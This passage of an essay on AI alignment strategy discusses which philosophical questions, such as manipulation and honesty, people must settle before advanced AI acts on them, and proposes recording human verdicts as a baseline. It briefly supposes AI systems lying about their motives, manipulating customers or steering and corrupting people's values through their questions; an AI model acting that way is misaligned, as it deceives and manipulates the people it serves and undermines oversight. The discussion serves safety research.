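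The older *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Dai could find five ways for this to go well:

- People answer the important questions beforehand and program the answers into AI.
- They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
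- AI learns philosophical reasoning from people.
- Everyone agrees to pause after building AI, and people spend thousands or even millions of years reflecting.
- AIs obey their users, and protect those who care about philosophy until they have worked out the answers.

Dai thinks something could easily go wrong on each route, because developers compete and large groups of people find it hard to coordinate.

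A commenter was most hopeful about the last route and asked why people couldn't use an obedient AI to work out how philosophical reasoning works. Dai replied that this is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much with it, although it will speed up technology. The commenter answered that if the problem is too hard for AI, that is true whether or not people start work on it now. And if AI would fail only because people had neglected the problem, the commenter argued, people could just tell the AI that they care about it.

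The second half of that answer works less well for value questions. Someone who tells an AI they care about fairness hasn't said what they would accept as a fair division, and may not know.

An obedient AI could still lay out a whole debate, with every view, the objections to it and the replies to those objections. But the number of arguments would grow very quickly. If each argument has three replies, the tenth round alone contains 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 arguments. People would have to decide which lines of argument to read, and two careful readers of the same ones could still disagree. If people had already stated what form an answer should take and agreed on a few cases, they could discard many lines of argument early.

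### Decisions that won't wait

Even if AI eventually becomes excellent at philosophy, companies and governments may have to act before then. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving such a problem may therefore mainly bring the release forward. A problem leaders don't understand won't delay the release, so Dai thinks that making neglected problems understandable can do more good than further work on familiar ones.

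A precise statement can help leaders see a problem quickly. A company executive who may never read a book about autonomy can see in a minute that the company's definition of manipulation allows a sales assistant to nag customers until they give in. The argument assumes that leaders would then wait to release the system, and some might release it anyway. Even so, the statement could make them more likely to use later AI to work on the problem.

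Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a position between Dai and the people who would leave everything for later. He agrees that a good future probably requires the right answers to many philosophical questions. But he thinks people now need only to take the next few steps well, and can do so without having those answers or knowing which procedure would produce them. He expects that sufficiently advanced AI will be capable of the kind of philosophy people would endorse, and worries more about whether it will be inclined to do it.

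He also thinks that many of the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are easy to recognise as bad without subtle philosophy. When a well-behaved AI is unsure about something less serious, it can often ask. People have always got some philosophical questions wrong, usually without disaster.

On this view, people should first state the questions that AI will have to act on without asking and where a mistake would be hard to undo. Manipulation is one of these, and Carlsmith thinks honesty may be similar. He also mentions early decisions about settling space, but *Which questions can't we punt?* would mostly leave those for later. The two positions are compatible because a question can be very dangerous to get wrong without being urgent. Together, they leave only a few questions that people should state in full this year.

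### Whether AI could write the statements too

AI can already propose definitions, list the possible meanings of a vague word and translate research papers into Lean. So far people have used it much more to prove things than to choose what to prove, but this could change quickly. In minutes, a later system may well define the terms and specify the form of the answer better than people can now. The last column of the table applies to that part of the work, so people should mostly wait to do it unless a decision depends on it.

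Verdicts on cases are harder to leave for later. An AI can predict whether people would call Irving's interview suit manipulative, but somebody has to check the prediction against what people think. Ten years from now, the people they ask may have picked up their views from AI. The way an AI asks could also steer the answer, as Carlsmith warns. In the discussion of the 2019 argument, Dai worries that an AI's questions could even corrupt the values of the person answering.

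Verdicts that people give now could serve as a baseline for checking later whether AI has changed their judgments. A doctor likewise needs a blood pressure reading from before treatment to know whether a drug has changed it. The baseline won't be perfect, because many people already ask AI for advice.

The records should include people's reasons and disagreements as well as their verdicts. Later systems could recover some of this from books and surveys, but published arguments come mostly from people who write for a living, and two authors seldom judge exactly the same case. Collecting the records would take little work. If 200 people from different backgrounds each spent two minutes on each of 50 cases, the total would be about 333 hours.

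One objection to doing this work now is that today's verdicts may be prejudiced. If people in 1850 had recorded their verdicts on whether women should earn as much as men, few people now would want an AI to treat them as correct. This is a good reason not to use today's verdicts as instructions, but they would still be evidence of what people thought before AI could influence their views. A system that rejected a verdict could also be required to answer the reasons people gave for it.

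People also learn from writing statements themselves, even if AI later writes better ones. Hiring someone for a job is easier if you have done the job yourself, and judging an AI's work is probably easier for the same reason. Benzmüller had been working on Gödel's argument for at least ten years when he rejected the proofs that relied on an empty case.
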